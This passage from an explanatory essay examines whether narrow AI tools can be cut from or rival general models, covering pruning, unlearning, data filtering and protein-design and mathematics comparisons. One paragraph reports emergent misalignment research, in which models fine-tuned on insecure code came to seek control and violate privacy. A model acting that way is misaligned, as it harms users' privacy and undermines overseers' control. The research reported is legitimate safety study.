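| None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Imitating written mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 10.1 | 62.2 | 5.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24.4 points, although the problems contained almost no programming. Training on chat raised the mathematics score nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The exception was chat quality, which improved much more when the training included chat.

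The model must have learned Python in pretraining, because 5,000 mathematics problems can't have taught it the language. The later training made it better at using that knowledge, so the result doesn't show that mathematics and programming are one ability. In another run, about 1,000 chat requests were enough to bring the programming score to 83.5.

Some of the improvement may be in how the model responds. Yin and colleagues repeated the work with an 8-billion-weight model, which scored 32.9 on programming before training on mathematics and 87.2 afterward. The smaller model had started at 58.5, although the larger one probably knew at least as much Python. In mathematics, however, Yin and colleagues checked the errors and found that most of the gain came from better reasoning rather than tidier answers.

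In other experiments, the answer format matters much more. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model whose score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65% after training on mathematical counterexamples. The first stage of training, in which the model only imitated examples, raised the score to 55%, largely because the model learned to give its answers in the expected format. Reinforcement learning added the last ten points.

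Not every skill improves this way. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-weight base model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, one field at a time. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

| Field of training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
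| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

All four kinds of training raised mathematics scores by 18 to 26 points. Logic scores reached 97.7% only when the model had trained on logic, and otherwise stayed between 26% and 33%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics but few such puzzles. If so, later training in one field can improve skills the model has half learned in other fields, but it can't substitute for training in a field the model has barely learned.

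In the science column, the base model's GPQA score rose from about 10% to 19.6% after training on mathematics. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, and both scores are below that. The rise is therefore more likely to mean that the model had begun to answer in the right form than that it had learned any science.

Training in one field can also weaken a model's performance in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they reversed the order, its final science score was 40.8%. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but reduced coding performance by 3.23%, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found for coding. Training on mathematics, code and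 puzzles together gave steadier results. Whether gains spread evidently depends on the two fields, the base model and the details of the training.

The training method makes an even bigger difference. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-weight base model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by imitating a larger model's solutions. The other wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct ones. Reinforcement learning raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.7 to 40.6 and left the instruction-following score at about 70. Imitation lowered the programming score to between 22 and 24 and the instruction-following score to about 42.

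Huan and colleagues attribute this to how much each method changes the model. Imitation shifts its wording towards another model's, including words unrelated to the mathematics. Reinforcement learning selects among solutions that the model could already write, so it changes the model less. Their measurements of the models' internal activity and word choice support this explanation. The science score of 10.1 after imitation in Yin and colleagues' table probably reflects similar damage, although a score so far below chance again suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required form.

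None of these specialists is a narrow tool. Reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly preserved or improved the model's other abilities. Imitation weakened some of them, but no one tried to remove them cleanly.

### Which skills seem to need breadth

A skill seems to need the least breadth when its training data contain everything the task requires. Every Sudoku has the same rules, for example, and a story for a small child needs only facts found in similar stories. Narrow training works for tasks like these, and it can produce a much smaller model than general training would.

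Tasks that keep changing are harder to learn through narrow training. Each ARC puzzle has a new rule, so a model that can already express rules flexibly, such as by programming, has a large advantage. Open-ended chat is a more extreme case, since a request can be about anything.

Programming tasks differ in how much knowledge they require from outside programming. To complete a sorting function, a model needs syntax, common patterns and some reasoning about algorithms, all of which it can probably learn from code and mathematics. To write a program that calculates income tax, it also needs the tax rules. A developer could add those to the training data, then some accounting, then enough ordinary English for the model to understand what the client is asking for. Each addition would be relevant to the job but would make the tool less narrow, though the developer could still leave out unrelated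 subjects such as Roman history.

How far a developer would have to go depends partly on whether a general model's breadth comes from many separate, task-specific mechanisms or from a single algorithm that it applies to everything, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. Gains in mathematics spread to programming, which suggests that the two share at least something, perhaps a habit of working through a problem in steps. Logic didn't improve without practice, which suggests that much of what a model learns is separate. If the shared part is small, a network could plausibly learn it from code alone. But if it is large and takes trillions of words of varied text to learn, a code-only model might predict programs very well and still be a weak programmer. Luo and colleagues' losses can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they don't measure whether the models can do a programmer's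 job.

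## Whether a general model can be reduced to one skill

Even if good coding needs broad training, a developer could train a network on broad data and then cut it down to its coding ability. That works only if the network can still code after the rest of it is removed.

### Why one skill is hard to cut out

A single neuron, the computing unit of a neural network, often responds to many unrelated inputs, which makes skills such as coding and cookery harder to separate. Michaud and colleagues discuss two explanations. Training may give a network no reason to keep each concept in its own neuron, so the network spreads concepts across many. The network may also have to represent more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

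A made-up layer with two neurons and three subjects shows the problem.

| Subject of the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Roman history | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can distinguish the subjects because each produces a different pair of numbers. If a developer who wants only Python deletes neuron B, Python is unharmed. Cooking and Roman history both still produce −0.5 in neuron A, so neither is completely lost, but later layers can no longer distinguish them. A developer who wants only cooking can't delete either neuron without damaging cooking.

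### Choosing what to prune

Pruning requires some measure of how much each part matters to the chosen skill. Michaud and colleagues remove a part and see how much the loss changes. If $g$ is a group of weights, such as all those going into and out of one neuron, its ablation score is

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta_g^{*}),y)\big]\right|.$$

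Here $f$ is the network, $\theta$ is its weights, $\theta_g^{*}$ is the same weights without group $g$, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples from the narrow task $\mathcal{D}_N$. If the average loss on Python is 1.30 with a neuron and 1.34 without it, the neuron's score is 0.04. The developer removes the groups with the lowest scores first. Because the method tests groups one at a time, two neurons that duplicate each other would both score zero, although deleting both could do a lot of harm.

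A language model has too many neurons to test like this, so Michaud and colleagues estimate the scores from the slope of the loss:

$$\hat{s}_g = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\cdot(\theta_g^{*}-\theta)\right|.$$

They need to calculate the slope only once for all the groups. In a model with about a billion weights, the logarithms of the estimated and true scores correlated at 0.80 for neurons. The estimates were nearly useless for the dimensions of the residual stream, the channel that carries information between layers, where the correlation was 0.05.

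Another approach is to tidy the network before cutting it. The developer trains it further on the narrow task while adding a "group lasso" penalty to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big] + \lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

The square root is the overall size of a group, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking a group from 0.1 to zero reduces the penalty as much as shrinking it from 1.0 to 0.9. Groups that contribute little to the narrow task therefore shrink to almost nothing, and the developer can delete them. A penalty on squared size would almost vanish for small groups, so they would stay small but never disappear.

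### Parity, digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues first tried pruning on networks that had learned a parity task with two separate families of subtasks. Each family had three simple subtasks and a fourth that combined them. They pruned the networks to keep the combined subtask from the first family. Accuracy dropped quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training restored it. Learning the combined subtask from scratch takes more training than that, so the pruned networks must have kept some of what they needed.

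The pruned network often kept some of the other family too. Even when the researchers pruned as heavily as they could without losing the first combination, a little retraining often brought back part of the second. How entangled the families were depended on the network's random starting weights. Training with the group penalty before pruning worked much better: the researchers could remove more neurons, and they couldn't recover the second combination at any level of pruning.

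They next tried to make small networks that recognise only the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7% accurate. Each small network had to reach 97%. For a given size, pruning the general network took fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

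The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, with predicting Python files as the narrow task. The researchers removed between 50% and 95% of its neurons, along with many of its residual-stream dimensions, and then trained what was left on Python. They compared the results with new networks trained on Python alone and with students distilled from a model with 8 billion weights. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token by minimising

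$$\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the possible tokens. This gives the student more information than the one token that actually came next. Even so, pruning reached a given loss with much less data than distillation or training from scratch for a network of the same size. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each size.

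Another result makes it doubtful that pruning had extracted the Python part of the model. In one run, the researchers removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions, and further training brought the loss back to the original model's level of about 1.3 nats. When they removed the same proportions at random, the loss after the same amount of training was 1.301. Careful selection helped at first, but the advantage disappeared after retraining. Python skill therefore seems to be spread widely through the network, and a damaged general model is a good starting point for relearning it.

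The pruned models were smaller, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else they could still do. Some pruning methods deliberately preserve a model's other abilities. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) selects neurons for a particular language, field or task, and presents keeping most of the general abilities as an advantage. This makes sense for a company that wants a cheaper model, but it doesn't produce a narrow tool.

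### Networks designed to come apart

In mixture-of-experts language models, as in the Google translation system that Drexler cited, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. These experts often specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than in subjects such as mathematics or law.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are partly specialized by subject. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) removed the experts that ranked highly for mathematics but not for any other field. The model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 77.1 to 67.3, while its science and coding scores changed by less than two points. So these experts mattered mainly to mathematics, but the model kept most of its mathematical ability without them. *PreMoE* (2025) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1,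 a large open model. Different fields shared 80–86% of their 128 most important experts, but only 4–16% of their top two.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) designed a model to be separable from the start. During pretraining, the router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. Most documents cover one subject, so experts gradually specialise by subject without anyone labelling the text. The researchers trained the model, which has 128 experts and 14 billion weights, on a trillion tokens.

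| Experts kept for one field | Loss of accuracy, ordinary model | Loss of accuracy, EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| 12.5% | about 15 points | about 3 points |

The full model performed about as well as an ordinary one, so making it separable did little to reduce its performance. In a smaller experiment, subsets of EMO also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. These results are the best evidence here for training a broad model and delivering a smaller one, because they show that much of the entanglement comes from how developers usually train networks.

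However, EMO is weak by current standards. It correctly answered about 43% of the questions on a general-knowledge test and 12% on a school-arithmetic test. The scores in the table also measure each subset only in its own field. Every subset keeps the attention layers and one expert that is always active, and these may contain a good deal of general knowledge.

### Unlearning, and how quickly it wears off

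Unlearning keeps the whole network but trains it to do badly at something. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on unwanted text. Another, representation misdirection (RMU), pushes the network's internal activity on that text towards a random pattern while trying to leave its activity on other text unchanged. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) studied the milder aim of getting a model to refuse requests outside its job, which restricts the model's use but needn't remove any ability.

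Retraining can show whether unlearning has removed a skill or only hidden it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested this on chess models' ability to escape check. Some models learned the skill and then unlearned it by gradient ascent, while others were never trained on replies to check. The researchers then trained all of them on chess without any such replies. Within 12 steps, the unlearned models gave legal escapes 81–91% of the combined probability of legal escapes and moves that left the king in check. The untaught models barely changed. When the researchers added the replies back, the untaught models needed 5–20 times as much training as models that had once had the skill. Unlearning had evidently left most of the skill in place.

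Distillation may make unlearning last. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses the unlearned model as the teacher of a student with random starting weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't inherit weights that might still encode the old skill. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that a model trained this way can match one trained only on harmless data. But the method takes a lot of compute, because the student has to train for as many steps as the original model did.

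### Leaving one field out of the training data

Developers can also prevent a model from learning a subject by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage.

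The researchers tested the models on questions about virology and laboratory methods, as a harmless substitute for knowledge of biological weapons. In the harder version, where the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, they matched the unfiltered model. The filtered models still scored lower on the virology and laboratory questions after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

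That amount of retraining is only about 0.055% of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about \$50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost over \$200,000 to make. Their filtered models could answer the questions when given a passage containing the answer, so the filter had removed facts but not the general ability to read and use them.

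Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights by filtering their training data. They found that deleting individual medical tokens worked better than deleting whole documents. Their largest model scored near chance on two medical exams, and an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline, but biology scores fell slightly.

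Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this damage to neighbouring fields more closely. They filtered documents, then took one gradient-ascent step on medical text after every 50 pretraining steps. The table shows how much the loss on correct answers rose in models with about a billion weights, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed to catch up.

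| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Retraining, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Every method harmed biology much more than general subjects. Suppression during pretraining made medicine about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did, but restoring it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining.

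Marosi and Antal help explain why retraining takes so little compute. They trained some chess models only on games without checks, then tested them on positions with a check. The models' top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models, so they had already learned most of what makes a good reply from ordinary chess. They were much worse at identifying which moves the check had made illegal.

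The same happened with a 7-billion-weight language model whose training data included only 3% of the usual amount of Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. After the Rust documents were restored, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the training that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Missing skills also took less training to add as the models improved at everything else. At three stages of training, teaching one model to name countries' capitals took 15%, 11% and then 1.8% of the tokens needed to learn them from scratch.

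These results give the one-ability view some support, since progress on other skills makes a missing skill easier to learn. But much of the help probably comes from closely related skills. When Marosi and Antal removed training on related positions, in which a move would expose the king, the rest of the chess data contributed 63% less. Removing random positions reduced the contribution by 19% or 33%.

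Filtering training data can also weaken a specific ability in models that are already narrow. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at viral proteins, while their loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about \$80.

Developers can instead keep the sensitive text and confine what the network learns from it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a network for biology, prevented text labelled as biology from changing the other weights, and then deleted the reserved part. The method slowed learning of other subjects by 6%, and the model needed seven times as much retraining to recover its knowledge of biology as a model treated with RMU. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe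 and colleagues (2026) used removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. In models with up to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its data.

### Removing one field and keeping only one

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had a gap in their knowledge but could still answer questions about law, history and everyday life. Making a coding tool this way would require removing every subject except coding, including subjects that nobody had thought to list. Removing medicine makes a model somewhat worse at biology, so removing every field related to coding, such as mathematics, logic and technical English, could make it much worse at coding.

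Successful filtering shows that a model can learn law without virology, but it doesn't show that a narrow tool can learn virology, or coding, without everything else. A developer who kept filtering until only code remained would end up with a network trained on code alone, with none of the benefits of broad training.

Pruning and removable modules avoid this because the network can learn from every subject before the developer removes anything. Roland and colleagues' modules could in principle cover many more fields, and the developer could remove any of them. But the part shared by all the modules would remain, and it might well include fluent English, common sense and general reasoning. A tool that kept these could probably learn a removed subject quickly, or use it straight away if given a textbook.

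### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning offers a different kind of evidence that networks share structure across subjects. Developers have found that training a model on harmful examples from one field can make it behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes models that tended to seek control and violate privacy after being trained on insecure code. The effect appears in many model families and sizes, although Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that it varies from question to question.

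Insecure code alone isn't enough to cause broad misbehaviour, because the effect largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. The paper traces the effect to a small set of directions in the network's internal activity, which exist before fine-tuning and are shared across four unrelated fields. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced rates of up to 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found that models fine-tuned on different fields all shared three of their five most important attention components. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

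This is strong evidence that a model's conduct in different fields depends on shared parts, but weaker evidence that its skills do. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data removes knowledge more easily than tendencies, because facts about a virus come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A coding tool made by narrowing a general model might therefore lose that model's knowledge of medicine but keep its character.

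### The general model has to exist first

Cutting down a general model can make the product narrower, but a laboratory must still build the general model and keep it secure. This matters for any rule that would allow the tool but forbid the model. Michaud and colleagues found that pruning needed less data than training from scratch, but they did not count the data somebody else had used to train Llama. Distillation also needs a teacher model, and Wang and colleagues had to train all 128 experts before they could discard 96 of them.

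Pruning an existing open model requires no new frontier training, and developers could improve the pruned model with more data from its field. It is unknown how far they could improve it before they needed a better general model. In the Python experiment, the pruned model reached the original's loss after several thousand steps of retraining. This shows that a smaller model can match its source at one task, but not that it can far surpass it.

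## Specialist and general models on the same tasks

Developers have tried specialist and general models on many of the same tasks. When a specialist model does better, the task evidently doesn't require broad ability. When a general model does better, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have trained on more data from the field, used far more computation or called specialist tools to do the difficult part.

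### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold learned to predict these shapes by training on structures measured in laboratories. For each new protein, it also collects the sequences of related proteins from other organisms and looks for positions that change together. If a change at position 12 usually comes with a change at position 80, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. The network uses many such clues to calculate the coordinates of the protein's atoms.

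AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million protein structures, according to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese review of AI in medicine. It takes minutes to produce information that used to take months or years of laboratory work. But it usually gives only one shape per protein, while real proteins change shape with temperature, their surroundings and what they are bound to. Details can be wrong even where the model's confidence score is high, so researchers still confirm important interactions by experiment.

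Newer narrow tools are much larger. ESMC, a protein language model, learns from amino-acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. *ESMC 6B*, the documentation for its largest version, lists 6 billion weights, billions of training sequences and about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. That is only about a hundredth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC, has produced an open atlas that greatly extends AlphaFold's collection.

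General models can now attempt the same task. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on proteins from CASP16, the 2024 round of a long-running contest in structure prediction. The agents could write and run programs, but they couldn't call AlphaFold or any other neural network. The score was GDT_TS, which compares a predicted structure with the measured one after laying the two over each other as closely as possible:

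$$\text{score} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids within $d$ ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). A prediction with 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of its amino acids within the four distances would score 55.

The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins when they could find and adapt a similar known structure. When a search found no match, they averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score. Agents also had trouble recognising good results, and physics-based scoring programs were barely better than chance at choosing the better of an agent's two attempts.

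These results don't support the idea that general reasoning can replace a specialist predictor. Looking up a similar protein and adjusting its structure is useful, but AlphaFold's advantage is largest on proteins with no similar known structure to copy.

### Recall, reasoning and training on sequences

In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, posted in December 2026, Ouyang objects to predictions that specialist models will soon disappear. Those predictions followed demonstrations by Anthropic and OpenAI, and a benchmark on which frontier models beat the best automated methods of the early CASP contests. Ouyang had tested Claude Mythos 5.1 some months earlier to see whether it could fold a protein as a human expert would, and monitored its written reasoning for signs that it was remembering the answer. Ouyang concludes that the models rely on recall.

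"Recall" could mean remembering one particular protein or having learned patterns from millions of them, as AlphaFold has. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) describes a test that helps to separate the two, using 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from families that almost nobody has written about. A model was given the beginning of each protein and had to predict the next amino acid. It then did the same for a copy with the amino acids shuffled. The difference in accuracy measures how much the model has learned about the order of amino acids in real proteins.

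| Model | Kind of model | Advantage on real over shuffled proteins, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein sequences only | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein sequences only | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | General | 2.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 |

Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. It beat every open protein language model that Tu ran, even though those models were built for this task. Memory of individual proteins can't explain this, because the latest Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close earlier relative.

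Tu concludes that Anthropic trained these models on large numbers of protein sequences. Their accuracy rises with the number of known sequences in a protein's family, as the specialists' does. Other general models were trained on plenty of text about biology but score close to zero on this test. So this skill seems to have come from adding another field's data to the training mixture, which is how Andrew Ng describes much of the progress in language models. Breadth may have helped Claude learn from the sequences, but the test can't show whether it did.

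The comparison also has gaps. Tu's main results include the version of ESMC with 600 million weights but not the one with 6 billion. ESM models normally use the amino acids on both sides of a missing one to predict it. ESM-2, an older ESM model, scored 34.6 points with both sides and 7.0 with only one.

Tu's finding is compatible with Ouyang's, since predicting the next amino acid is a different task from predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. A model could identify plausible sequences and still be unable to predict their shapes without a reference.

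### Designing new proteins

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. A small designed protein that does this is called a binder. To make one, a designer chooses where on the target it should attach, invents a shape that fits there and finds a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape. The designer then uses a structure predictor to discard the least promising candidates. A laboratory makes the rest and tests which ones attach to the target, and the share that do is called the hit rate.

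Anthropic and OpenAI both tried general models on this job in 2026, but divided the steps differently. The table draws on Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) and, for OpenAI's experiment, *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Step | Claude, August | GPT-6.2, November |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how the proteins will meet | Claude | GPT-6.2 |
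| Designing the shape | Specialist models, which Claude ran | GPT-6.2, by reasoning and writing code |
| Choosing the amino acids | Specialist models, which Claude ran | Specialist models |
| Discarding weak candidates | Claude, using specialist models | Specialist models |
| Designs that bound | 354 of 1,320 (26.8%) | 35 of 322 (10.9%) |

### Claude as an operator of specialist tools

Claude received a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens, internet access, papers on protein design and a large allowance of computing time, then worked without scientific guidance. When Claude Mythos Preview handled all the targets in one 48-hour session, 26.7% of its designs bound their targets, compared with 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. With a separate 24-hour session for each target, Mythos Preview reached 35.1%. Anthropic puts the typical rate in current design campaigns at 10–15%.

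Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that made and tested the proteins, didn't know which model had designed each protein. It has also run public competitions on several of the same targets. On TREM2, Claude's hit rate was 80%, against 38.3% for comparable competition entries. Claude's best binders were stronger than five of six competition winners.

Success varied a lot between targets. None of 90 designs was confirmed to bind maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with few places for a binder to attach. Opus 4.8 designed several binders for TNFα, a difficult target involved in inflammation, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview designed none, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

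Claude, the tools and the prompt together produced these hit rates. Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude hadn't learned any new protein physics. It coordinated specialist models that designers already use, such as RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN, and the prompt included guidance on which tools to use, how they tend to fail and which of their scores to trust.

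In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) wondered how Claude could beat human designers with the same tools. Wilke now mainly credits ESMFold2, which was only a few months old and which few designers were using. The prompt told Claude to score candidates with it. If Wilke is right, much of Claude's advantage over earlier campaigns came from a better narrow tool.

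A fairer comparison would give human experts ESMFold2 and the same instructions and computing budget as Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says Claude could spend up to \$10,000 per target, more than most designers can afford. Anthropic compared Claude with past campaigns and competition entries, so Claude's advantage over a well-equipped expert is unknown.

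Still, none of the specialist models could have run the campaign. ESMFold2 can't read 30,000 tokens of advice, install another group's software or decide to try a different part of the target. Adaptyv notes that just setting up a structure-prediction tool could once take hours of debugging. Claude's generality mattered for this work, which people with broad skills used to do.

General models can also improve specialist ones. In September, Anthropic reported that an internal general-purpose model had rewritten the code of more than 30 specialist biology models in just under four weeks. The rewritten models ran about four times as fast on average.

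### GPT-6.2 as a designer

OpenAI gave its general model more of the design work. In one example in 凤凰网, the model first proposed how a binder might meet its target, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the contact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding on all five targets. But 18 of the 35 binders were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

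The specialist design model RFdiffusion had a hit rate of 19% in its original 2023 paper. GPT-6.2's 10.9% is well below that and near the bottom of Anthropic's typical range. As OpenAI points out, hit rates depend on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing and on what it counts as binding. This also weakens any comparison with Claude's 26.8%. Specialist models chose the amino acids and the candidates, so some of the 35 successes are due to them.

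In a second laboratory experiment, OpenAI's partner made 182 versions of six small antibodies with redesigned binding-loop sequences, and 70% of them bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 66% still bound. These rates are high partly because the designs started from antibodies that already worked. It is hard to judge the rates without a specialist model's results on the same antibodies.

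OpenAI also ran tests on a computer, which are cheaper but don't involve making the protein.

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a chosen overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

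In a summary quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), OpenAI says that an internal research model matched or beat specialist models on many protein design tasks. GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing three-dimensional structures. oaoage adds that memorised examples may have raised some of the scores, and that the models are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence. RFdiffusion is also no longer the newest tool of its kind, since Claude had used RFdiffusion3 three months earlier.

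GPT-6.2 is nevertheless the better example for the one-ability view. Claude's latest models appear to have learned from sequence databases, but GPT-6.2 shows almost no sign of this in Tu's test. Its design skill probably comes more from geometry, programming and written biology. It also follows instructions in ordinary language, such as a request for a certain number of helices, almost perfectly, while the specialist models can't follow them at all.

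Some developers are trying to combine specialist and general knowledge in one system. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026) describes Tetra-1, a model from the Chinese start-up SimpleX that generates protein structures in the middle of its written reasoning. SimpleX says Tetra-1 beats AlphaFold 3 and Claude Opus 5.5 on unfamiliar structures and on complexes of several molecules.

OpenAI has a specialist life-sciences model too, GPT-Rosalind, which can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, GPT-Rosalind scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, the highest score of any model available at the time. On LABBench2, which includes literature searches and protocol design, it beat the general GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks.

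### Mathematics

In early 2024 the best systems for olympiad mathematics were specialists. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes one of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. A conventional program uses fixed rules to list everything that follows from the problem. If that doesn't produce the proof, a small language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. DeepMind trained the language model from scratch on 100 million machine-generated examples, with no ordinary text. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

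AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, covers more of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. It learned by attempting millions of problems and training on the proofs that passed. DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of that year's six problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

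At the next year's olympiad, a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had prepared it for this task by giving it extra training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions.

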